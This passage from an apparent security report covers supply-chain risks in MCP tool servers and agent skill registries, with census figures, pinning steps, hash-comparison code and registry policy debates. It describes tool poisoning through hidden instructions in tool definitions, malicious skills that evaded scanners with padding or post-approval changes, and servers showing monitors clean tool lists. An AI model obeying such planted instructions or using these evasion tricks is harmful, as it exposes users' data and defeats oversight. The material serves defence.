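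The share of servers flagged, multiplied by the share of flags that were correct, gives a corrected estimate. For servers open to the network without a login, the estimate is 9.57% × 0.71, or about 6.8%.

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Flags that were correct | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without a login | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| A dependency with no fixed version | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
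| Fetches addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| Forwards the caller's token | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Careless handling of secrets | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
| Broader permissions than it needs | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
| Runs input as a command or as code | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Hidden instructions in a tool definition | 0% | Nothing to check | None |

The scanner did well when a short piece of text was enough to identify a problem, but badly when that required following a value through the program. Five out of six alerts about running input as a command were wrong.

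11.1% of the servers had at least one high-severity finding, or about 7.6% after correcting for false alarms. The true share may be higher, because the correction doesn't account for weaknesses the scanner missed. These estimates are approximate, because one person did all the labelling and labelled only 42 findings for each kind of weakness.

The scanner found no tool poisoning. Kraishan calculates from this that at most 0.027% of servers contain openly worded poisoning, but the calculation counts all 14,353 servers as checked. The scanner looked for poisoning in tool definitions, which it recovered from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. The same formula applied to 4,238 gives an upper limit of about 0.09%. The scanner could also have missed disguised instructions, or a remote server that sends definitions absent from its published code.

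GitHub stars were a poor guide to which servers had weaknesses. The share of servers with high-severity findings was lowest in the most popular tenth (7.5%) and highest in the second-least popular tenth (18.6%). That peak probably has nothing to do with popularity, since 7,156 servers had no stars and the lowest tenths would all consist of them. Among servers of the same size and age, the odds of a high-severity finding were roughly a fifth as high for one with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But popular servers tend to be larger, and larger servers had more findings. Stars, size, age and the other visible facts together explained very little of the variation.

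### How often registry entries change

In the census, 8,900 servers had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1% changed their description, packages or web address between versions. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning the description or destination changed but the identifiers did not. About nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had rewritten the short description in their registry entry, which makes the finding less alarming than it sounds.

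The 370 servers that moved to a different host machine under the same name deserve more attention, though most of the moves may be routine. Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. This is only a correlation, which Kraishan attributes to loosely run projects tending both to rewrite their entries and to leave weaknesses in their code.

Bharti followed the registry for 89 days, until 28 July 2026, by comparing 120 saved copies of it. Bharti operates a scanner that rates registry entries and so has an interest in the subject, but other researchers can repeat the main counts from the published data. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If each day's changes affected different servers, the share that changed within 30 days would be:

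```
1 - (1 - 0.01465)^30 = 0.358, or about 36%
```

The measured share was 11.9%, because the same servers changed repeatedly. The 5% of servers that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes, and three-quarters did not change. Kraishan's 51.1% is higher partly because it excludes servers with only one version and covers up to eleven months.

Servers change most often when they are new. In Bharti's data, servers had 38 changes per 1,000 server-days in their first week and 6.9 by the tenth week. Part of that gap arises because the two figures come from different groups of servers, but in a group that Bharti could follow throughout, the rate still fell from 20.2 to 6.9. Someone who reviews a server on its launch day will often have to repeat the work within days, so it makes sense to wait a week or two unless the need is urgent.

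Comparing hashes for every approved server takes little computation and catches every change to a server's description. Bharti found that rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would catch about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed later, and none of the new arrivals.

Neither study observed the tools themselves. A server can rewrite every tool definition without changing its registry entry, and Bharti knew of no study that had measured how often this happens.

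### A pinned server that kept changing

Pinning means recording exactly what was approved and refusing anything that differs. Many people pin only the server's version number. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a workstation at the network security company Corelight where AI coding assistants started each server at an exact version. Over five weeks, one server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

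The assistants started their servers with the launcher `uvx`. This server's project supplied a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package the server depends on. `uvx` did not use the lock file, and resolved the dependencies again from PyPI whenever it rebuilt the server's environment.

Malicious code in any of those packages would have had the server's access. On this workstation, the servers could reach the company's firewall and ten other management systems, and in one week they connected to them over 1,600 times. Attackers have already put malware into packages that many servers use. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes an attack on 18 npm packages, including some that the official TypeScript development kit indirectly depends on, so a server could have exposed its users to the malware even if its author had released no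 update.

Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or image build. The sample was not random, so the share may be different elsewhere. The share is far above the 2.75% in the census, but the census scanner looked only for dependencies with no version limit, and a dependency that allows a range of versions can also change.

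Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once from a lock file with hashes, starting the installed program directly and switching off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started these servers 457 times, and the installed packages always matched the original list.

### What to pin

A complete pin has several levels, because each one misses changes that another can catch. For Example's mail server, the company would record the following:

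| Level | What to record | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `@example/mail` 2.3.0 | A changed file or dependency under the same number |
| Package hash | The hash of the downloaded package | Changes in the packages it depends on |
| Dependency tree | A lock file with the version and hash of every package | Code that the server downloads after launch |
| Tool definitions | The full text and hash of each definition | New code behind an unchanged definition |
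| Remote host | The exact web address | New code or a new owner at the same address |

The record needs an exact version because the label "latest" can move unexpectedly. The registry recommends version numbers such as 2.3.0, but Model Context Protocol's versioning rules allow any text that doesn't look like a range. If the registry can't interpret a new version's text as an ordinary version number, it always marks that version as the latest.

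The third level takes the most work. For an npm package, the reviewer can create the lock file on the isolated machine:

```
npm install --save-exact --ignore-scripts @example/mail@2.3.0
```

This writes two files, `package.json` and `package-lock.json`. After the review, the company copies both files to each user's machine and runs:

```
npm ci --ignore-scripts
```

The second command installs exactly the packages in the lock file and stops if a package's hash doesn't match. The `--ignore-scripts` option prevents packages from running code during installation, though a few packages need to. The host's settings should then start the installed program with `node`. If they still use `npx`, it may choose the dependencies again.

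Pinning a container image by its hash, as in the launch command for Example's sandbox, covers the first three levels. For a remote server, the company can pin only the tool definitions and the address.

### Hashing a tool definition and comparing it

The current version of the protocol makes tool lists easier to compare. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, a server's list no longer varies between connections, and servers should return their tools in a consistent order. The list can still depend on the user's permissions, so the host should compare lists it obtained with the same scopes.

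The procedure has four steps:

1. At approval, the host saves the full text and the hash of every tool definition.
2. Each time it receives a list from the server, it hashes the definitions again in the same way.
3. It compares the hashes before the model sees any of the new text.
4. It hides new and changed tools from the model until somebody approves them.

In Python, the hashing and comparison could look like this:

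```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()

def compare(approved, listed):
    now = {t["name"]: fingerprint(t) for t in listed}
    if len(now) != len(listed):
        raise ValueError("two tools have the same name")
    return {
        "added": sorted(now.keys() - approved.keys()),
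        "removed": sorted(approved.keys() - now.keys()),
        "changed": sorted(n for n in now.keys() & approved.keys()
                          if now[n] != approved[n]),
    }
```

`approved` contains the saved names and hashes, and `listed` contains the definitions that have just arrived. Sorting the fields (`sort_keys`) keeps the hash the same if a server sends them in a different order. The hash covers the whole definition, including the annotations and the descriptions of input fields, because a hash of the main description alone would miss instructions hidden in an input field.

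Suppose that Example adds a sentence to the description of `send_message` and introduces a tool for exporting the whole mailbox. The comparison would return:

```json
{
  "added": ["export_mailbox"],
  "removed": [],
  "changed": ["send_message"]
}
```

The host would keep offering the unchanged tools and hide these two. An approver would then compare the new text with the saved text.

Small differences in how two programs prepare text for hashing can cause false alarms. Bharti's scanner removed surrounding spaces first, but a later check did not, and this mismatch accounted for 34 of 781 apparent changes. The same function should produce both the saved and the new hash. It should not clean up the text much, since an attacker can hide instructions in unusual or invisible characters.

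Each tool list also comes with a value called `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which the host may treat the list as fresh. In Model Context Protocol's example it is 300,000 (five minutes), after which the host requests the list again. A host can also ask the server to send a notice when its tools change. These notices are useful for honest servers, but a malicious server could send none, so the host should compare every list it receives, whether or not there was a notice. A long `ttlMs` doesn't help an attacker introduce a new definition, because the model keeps reading the approved one until the host fetches the list again.

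The host, or a gateway that carries all of its traffic, has to make the comparison. A malicious server could send a separate monitoring program a clean list while sending the user a poisoned one.

The company can look for changes in a remote server's code by repeating some of the reviewer's test calls every week or so and comparing the results. However, an operator could recognise the test account and treat it differently.

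### Which changes need fresh approval

If the host asked about every change, people would soon approve them without reading, as they do with other permission prompts. The company can reserve fresh approval for changes that affect what the server can do or what the model reads:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or any change to a definition | Hide the tool until an approver has read the difference |
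| A new package version | Keep the old version running until the new one passes review |
| A different hash under the same version number | Block, and ask the publisher why |
| New versions of dependencies only | Check them for known malware and repeat the test calls before updating the lock file |
| A remote address on a different host | Disconnect until the company's documentation confirms the move, then approve again |
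| A request for broader scopes | Treat it as a new approval |
| A new owner of the account, domain or package | Repeat the identity checks and the approval |
| A tool removed, or the registry description reworded | Record it |

Kraishan recommends that the registry treat a move to a different host as a breaking change that needs the user's consent again. The registry doesn't do so yet, so the user's host application or the company has to enforce the rule.

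An update usually takes less time to review than a new server because the reviewer can concentrate on what has changed. Docker reviews updates this way in its server catalogue, pinning each local server to one commit and handling every update as a separate change request. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read the incoming code and label the risks they find, and a person makes the final decision. The security company Bishop Fox similarly recommends that companies pin community packages in an internal registry and review them again before moving to a newer version.

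### When a security fix is waiting

Pinning also keeps out security fixes. The MCP project's example server for Git, the version-control program, has a setting meant to confine it to one repository. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) describes a flaw that let the server bypass this setting until the release of 28 October 2026. A company that had pinned the previous release would still have the flaw unless someone had updated the pin.

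Lock files go out of date too. When Corelight froze one community server from its lock file, 40 of its packages, including some important for security, were older than the ones the launcher would have fetched that day.

Automatic updates would bring in fixes sooner, but also malware. Google (2026) reports that very large attacks on open-source packages increased in 2025 and early 2026, and expects further growth. A company can reduce the risks of both malware and late fixes by handling routine updates and security fixes differently. Routine updates can wait several days in case other users find malware. A security fix should go to a reviewer the same day. If nobody can review it that quickly, the company can disconnect the server or hide the affected tool until someone does. A tight sandbox makes the wait safer. For example, a Git server that can access only one folder can do little harm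 outside it, even before the flaw is fixed.

This only works if somebody learns of the flaw. Corelight's James Lagermann told Zorz that he has the servers he maintains checked for vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. Ordinary vulnerability scanners have difficulty checking a server that starts through `npx`, because it appears in no dependency file. A lock file gives scanners a list to check, but they can still miss flaws that have no entry in the public vulnerability databases, such as those Glow Labs found in the abandoned example servers.

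Each approval should also have an expiry date, so that somebody regularly checks whether the project still has a maintainer.

### From a report to the installed copy

Suppose a researcher discovers that version 2.3.0 of Example's mail server sends messages to a stranger, and reports it to npm and the official registry. If the registry's maintainers agree that it is malware, they change the entry's status to `deleted`. Under the Model Context Protocol's moderation policy, the entry can normally still be read through the registry's API. The maintainers erase it only in extreme cases, such as when the text itself is unlawful.

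Example may also be able to withdraw the version itself. The registry's FAQ still says that publishers cannot delete a server, but a copy of the registry's code on GitCode includes a change from February 2026 that lets them mark a version as `deprecated` or `deleted`. They can add a message of up to 500 characters, for instance to recommend a safe version. The record would then look something like this:

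```json
{
  "status": "deleted",
  "statusChangedAt": "2026-12-05T09:00:00Z",
  "statusMessage": "Sends mail to a stranger. Use 2.3.1."
}
```

Anyone with permission to publish the server can also reverse the change, so a thief with Example's login could reactivate the harmful version. The February change describes no exception for servers the maintainers removed, so it is unclear whether a malicious publisher could restore them.

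The next step depends on the directories that copy the registry. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* says they are expected to fetch new data regularly, for example hourly. It recommends that they keep each server's status up to date and says they "may prefer" to drop deleted servers, but it doesn't require either. A directory that requests everything that has changed since its last visit will receive deleted servers too. The registry's ordinary list leaves them out, so a directory that relies on that list and only adds and updates entries will keep showing the harmful server.

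A missing entry is also ambiguous, because it could mean either a fault or a withdrawal. Bharti recorded 778 times when a server disappeared from the registry and later returned, nearly always with an identical entry, so most of these disappearances were probably temporary faults. Only 133 servers were missing at the end of the 89 days. A company that monitors its approved servers should therefore request the status of each one by name.

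Changing a server's status in the registry doesn't remove its package from npm. npm can take down malware, but for an outdated package the usual step is a deprecation notice, which doesn't prevent installation. The abandoned packages that Glow Labs counted have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, according to Zorz, and five of them are among the hundred most popular MCP packages on npm.

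None of these steps affects a copy already on someone's machine. Hosts are not expected to read the official registry directly, and a frozen server can start without downloading anything from npm. Pinning makes this problem slightly worse, because a pinned copy keeps running after other users have moved to a safe version. A help page from the small hosting service mctx, *When a Server You Use Is Deleted*, tells users to remove the server by hand from each host they use.

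A company needs a record of which machines have which servers, so that it can do the following as soon as it learns of a withdrawal:

1. Stop the server and delete its entry from every host's settings.
2. Delete the installed package and any copy in the launcher's cache, keeping one isolated copy for investigators.
3. Revoke the server's access and refresh tokens at the service that issued them. Removing the server from the host may leave these tokens valid.
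4. Replace every other secret the server could read. For Example's server in its sandbox, the mail token is the only one. Without a sandbox, the list could include every password and key on the machine.
5. Check the mail service's logs for messages that the server sent, read or deleted.

A remote server can keep running after its listing is withdrawn. The operator still has whatever data users sent, and a proxy may still hold its own token for the service behind it. If a start-up's proxy for Example's mail turns out to be harmful, disconnecting it from the host ends only the host's connection to the proxy. The start-up can keep reading the user's mail until the user revokes its access in their Example account settings.

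## How open publishing should be

Withdrawing a harmful server does little for people who have already installed it, which is a reason to be stricter about who can publish. But stricter rules also keep out honest authors, and somebody has to pay for enforcing them. There are roughly four positions on how strict the rules should be.

The official registry's maintainers want to keep the base list open and leave curation to others. At the launch in September 2025, the Model Context Protocol project argued that users' needs differ, so each host's marketplace should choose servers for its own users. Companies with strict security requirements can build private lists from the same data. An early FAQ from the project gives a more practical reason, to avoid "maintenance burden and subjective decisions". An open list also lets newcomers publish without anyone's approval and gives researchers a public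 record to study.

A second position is that people should install servers only from curated directories. Island makes the best case for this in its report on FakeGit. The attackers relied on people and agents finding their repositories through open search, which a catalogue of reviewed servers would replace. Island's advice is for companies, which can follow it without restricting what anyone else publishes. Applying it to everyone would require hosts to refuse unlisted servers, which Claude currently accepts.

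Others would require a verified identity or a signature from every publisher. Google has chosen to require verified identity for Android, its phone operating system, and says this will improve security and prevent malware. OpenAI already verifies publishers for its own directory, and McCann's countersigning proposal would make signatures compulsory. The main argument is accountability, because a banned publisher would need a new identity to return and victims would know whom to pursue.

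The fourth position is to let anyone publish but strictly limit what a host allows. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) combines a registry's verdicts with controls on an agent's actions. It points out that nobody has published how many dangerous skills the scanners at ClawHub, a large skill registry, miss, so a clean rating doesn't mean a skill is harmless. The paper deliberately reports no detection rate against malicious skills, so it is more useful as an argument for limits than as evidence that they work. Limits also can't stop a server from misusing access it legitimately needs.

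### Whether identity deters attackers

Identity checks would make large campaigns more expensive. FakeGit used about 6,600 GitHub profiles. Android registration costs $25 and requires government ID, according to daily.dev's *F-Droid says Google’s Android developer verification plan is an ‘existential’ threat*. Registering 6,600 profiles on those terms would cost $165,000, and finding that many identity documents would be harder still. But the attackers could have managed with fewer profiles. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, describes a single ClawHub account that put the same malicious code into most of its skills.

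An identity check doesn't help when attackers take over a real publisher's account or release process. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) describes how attackers reportedly stole publishing tokens from MemTensor, which makes memory software for agents, and released malware in its name.

Signatures have a similar weakness. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports on skills that included a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. The signature covered only the updater, which loaded the attackers' file from the same folder when it started.

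Nobody seems to have measured how much malware identity checks prevent. Few of the malicious versions in Santos-Grueiro's npm census came through a project's own trusted publisher. This is weak evidence that stronger checks help, because many packages don't use trusted publishing and attackers who create their own packages don't need it. F-Droid, an independent Android app store, argues that malware keeps appearing in Google's Play Store (heise's *F-Droid*). That shows some attackers get through, but not how many were deterred.

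### F-Droid and the developers who won't register

Google planned to introduce its Android rule in September 2026, starting in Brazil, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The rule also covers developers who don't use the Play Store. F-Droid, which offers about 5,000 open-source apps, says the rule would end the project.

F-Droid objects partly on technical grounds. It signs apps with its own key, but Google's plan allows only one signature for each app, so F-Droid's copies would no longer install. F-Droid could try to register the apps itself, but it says it can't take over the identity of other people's software or force volunteers to register with Google.

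Other critics worry more about privacy and power. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) argues that requiring legal names endangers developers. The letter's signatories, including the Free Software Foundation and the makers of the Vivaldi browser, object to Google becoming the gatekeeper for rival ways of distributing apps (heise's *Android*).

These are predictions, and I know of no count of developers who have left. A registry could answer part of the privacy objection by verifying publishers' identities privately and displaying only pseudonyms. Publishers would then have to trust the registry to keep their real names private.

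F-Droid's method is an alternative to identity checks. According to TechSpot, F-Droid reviews every package for features that work against the user, publishes all the source code and signs each app. Users trust the store, so they don't need to know who wrote the app. This method could suit an open-source local server by a pseudonymous author, but it wouldn't work for a remote server, because the store would have no package to sign.

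The comparison with Android has limits. Google's rule covers all certified Android devices, so a developer who refuses to register loses most potential users, while someone who refuses OpenAI's identity check can still publish a tool server elsewhere. But Android confines each app by default, and a local server usually runs with all of the user's privileges, so trusting the wrong author can do more damage.

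### What reviewing every server would cost

Kraishan's census gives a starting point for the cost of human review. Suppose that a review takes an hour and that a full-time reviewer works 160 hours a month:

```
72,606 versions / 11 months  = about 6,600 versions a month
6,600 versions x 1 hour      = 6,600 hours a month
6,600 hours / 160 hours      = about 41 people
```

An hour is optimistic for someone who has to call every tool and read the start-up code. Reviewing less would reduce the number of people:

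| What people review | Hours a month | People |
|---|---|---|
| Every version, for an hour | 6,600 | 41 |
| Only versions with tools that change something, if these are 65% | 4,290 | 27 |
| New servers for an hour, and the changed parts of updates for 15 minutes | 3,126 | 20 |
| New servers only, for an hour | 1,968 | 12 |
| The riskiest tenth of versions, for an hour | 660 | 4 |
| The riskiest tenth, with 15 minutes for each update | 313 | 2 |

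The 65% comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which found that tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, made up that share of tool use by February 2026. Their share of servers may be different. The riskiest tenth is only an assumption, and reviewers would still need a quick way to identify it.

Reviewing only new servers would save work but miss harmful updates like the one to `postmark-mcp`. Kraishan also counted 16,627 changes to servers' descriptions, packages and addresses. Spending an hour checking each change would take nine people about a year of full-time work, and they would still miss updates that changed only the code.

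The eleven-month average is also badly out of date. According to Bharti, the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers between 30 April and 28 July 2026. That is about 5,300 new servers a month, which would occupy 33 reviewers even without any updates to review. By 15 November the registry returned about 185,000 more version entries than Kraishan had found in August. Reviewing all of these additional entries would have taken roughly 330 to 460 people, depending on the date of the August copy.

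A few servers may account for much of this, since one had 1,159 published versions by August. AI also makes servers easier to build. Stein detected AI assistance in 62% of new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

The speed of review matters as well as its cost. Among the servers in Kraishan's census that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. If versions wait a week for review, reviewers will approve many that the author has already replaced.

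Software could do the first pass, leaving people to check only what it flags. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on malicious and harmless skills. The best detector overall missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If it did equally well on tool servers, it would flag about 416 harmless versions in a month with 6,600 releases. Fewer than three people could check those flagged versions. At the autumn rate, the work would take 21 to 29 people.

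Registries probably can't expect that result in practice. None in the study used the best detector, and the best one they did use missed 4.9% of malicious skills but flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. Results also depended heavily on the language model behind the detector. On one set of real skills, Tencent's detector scored 0.16 with one model and 0.79 with another, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The detectors are also open source, so attackers can keep rewriting a skill until it passes.

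### ClawHub before and after its malware wave

ClawHub, the skill registry for the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, faced the choice between openness and control after a wave of malware early in 2026. Koi audited all 2,857 skills on the site and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. Many listed a prerequisite program that stole the passwords of users who installed it.

OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill. Skills judged harmless were approved automatically, malicious ones were blocked, and suspicious ones stayed available with a warning. ClawHub also began rescanning every active skill daily. At first, the scan ran after publication. Anyone can still publish, but OpenClaw's *Using ClawHub* now describes new releases as hidden while the checks run.

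| Date in 2026 | Skills | Judged malicious | Share | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Koi |
| 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% | Koi |
| 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% | ClawHub's automated review |

The fall to 0.3% makes the scans look more effective than they probably were. ClawHub grew so fast that even if all 824 malicious skills had stayed and nobody had added more, their share would have dropped to 1.2%. Koi and ClawHub also used different methods, and *ClawHub Security Signals* warns against treating its automated verdicts as established facts.

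Some attacks got through. *MalSkills* (2026) found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on ClawHub and two other registries with security checks. Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One began with a malicious command followed by 22 MB of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Another passed ClawHub's audit despite using nearly the same trick as the February campaign.

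The scans also flag many legitimate skills. The May review marked 37.8% of skills as suspicious, including a known OpenClaw maintainer's remote control for Roku televisions. One of ClawHub's scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, advised against installing 45.8% of the skills for which Yang and colleagues collected its reports.

Unlike the official MCP registry, ClawHub stores what it lists and can block a download. But it can't control content that a skill fetches later. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a security company's test in which a harmless skill passed the checks of several popular marketplaces, and the company then changed the content at a web address the skill used. The operator of a remote server could make a similar change.

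Older stores have had similar problems after approval. *ClawHub Security Signals* cites a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The study found that vetting was weak and that developers changed the software behind a skill after approval. In browser extension stores, many rule-breaking extensions resembled ones the stores had already vetted, and they remained available after researchers discovered them. Malicious PyPI packages remained on mirror sites, much as a withdrawn server can remain in a directory that copied the registry.

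These stores are imperfect guides to MCP. A browser extension's text doesn't normally go to a model that can also use the user's other tools, so extension reviewers have less reason to look for hidden instructions.

### Gatekeepers and their badges

A directory's operator can favour its own products. ClawHub's rules are a mild example. Certain short names install OpenClaw's official package, while community packages require the full name (OpenClaw). This protects users from impostors, but it also gives the operator's packages the easiest names. GitHub's hand-picked list is harder to judge because GitHub hasn't published its criteria.

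I have found no measurement of such favouritism among tool directories. Public criteria and appeals would make it easier to detect. An open base list limits the harm, because a rejected author can still publish there and other directories can list the server. The author then mainly loses visibility, which can still be serious for a small developer.

Badges may also lead users to stop checking for themselves. ThreatRoundup reports that a malicious skill was still on skills.sh in November 2026 with three security audits marked "PASS". This shows that badges can be wrong, but not that they make users careless. Without badges, many users would probably rely on stars and download counts, which attackers can inflate.

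A tool server's badge would be more informative if it showed the risk level separately from the audit result, as ClawHub does for skills. ClawHub's risk level reflects how much power a skill has, so a skill that publishes posts can be rated medium risk even if it seems to do exactly what it claims (OpenClaw). The badge should also give the server's version and the date of the review.

### Who answers for harm

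A free server's author may be anonymous, so a company that suffers a loss may have nobody to claim against. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements, gives some publishers legal duties.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in their products. According to TechInformed, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most other duties, including secure design and support, begin on 11 December 2027. The European Commission published non-binding guidance in July 2026 (Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026)).

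Whether the Act applies depends largely on whether the publisher is acting commercially. A company that sells a local mail server in the EU would normally be a manufacturer. Example may be one too, even though its server is free, because the server supports a service that Example sells. A hobby project with no revenue, paid support or commercial licence is exempt, according to CRA Experts' *Open source and the CRA*. Accepting donations doesn't automatically end the exemption, but it can if only donors receive updates (Sorena).

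The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards. These are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps develop. Stewards are exempt from the Act's fines. The foundation behind MCP could be a steward for the protocol's development kits, but probably not for the thousands of servers that other people list in the registry.

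It is less clear whether the Act applies to remote servers. The Act covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, if the manufacturer is responsible for it. A remote server offered as a separate online service may fall outside the Act, though other laws can still apply.

These duties should make honest companies fix and report flaws faster. They would have done little about the developer of `postmark-mcp`, who gave the package away and ignored Koi's questions.

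### Matching the rule to what a server can do

A single admission rule would be too strict for a weather server or too loose for one that makes payments. Stein classifies tools by whether they read, reason or act, how general they are, and how serious the consequences could be. A tool that can only look up tickets is near one end of this scale, and a tool that controls a whole computer is near the other. Stein proposes the classification for monitoring AI agents, but a directory or a company could adapt it for admitting servers:

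| What the server can reach | Example | Who may publish | Check before admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data, with no access to files or secrets | Weather server in a sandbox | Anyone who proves control of a name | Automatic scan |
| Private data on the user's machine, with no way to send it out | Search of one folder | The same, including pseudonymous authors | Scan, and a person reads the tool definitions |
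| Changes that are easy to undo | Editor for one folder with backups | The same, with a working contact for security reports | A person also tests every tool and reads changes in each update |
| Payments, messages, deletion, or control of a browser or computer | Trading server | A verified person or company, or a store that reviews and signs the package | A person reviews every release, and routine updates wait several days |
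| Private data on the operator's machine | Remote mail server | A verified company that the customer can hold to a contract | Identity, control of the address, and tests with a separate account |

A server's place in the table has to depend on the limits the host enforces, because authors can describe their servers however they like. A weather server without a sandbox belongs in the fourth row, since it can read the user's files and send them anywhere. If a server requests broader access, it should meet the stricter rule before the host grants that access.

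The official registry can stay open under this arrangement, because directories and companies apply the table when they decide what to admit. They will need enough reviewers to do this. If a tenth of all versions fell into the fourth row, reviewing each for an hour would take four people at the eleven-month average, but 33 to 46 at the autumn rate. A directory can reduce this work by listing fewer servers.

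Authors can make admission easier by splitting their servers. Example could offer one local server that only searches and drafts mail and another that can also send it. The first would need a lighter review if its network access were restricted to Example's mail service, and people who prefer to press "Send" themselves would not have to install the second.
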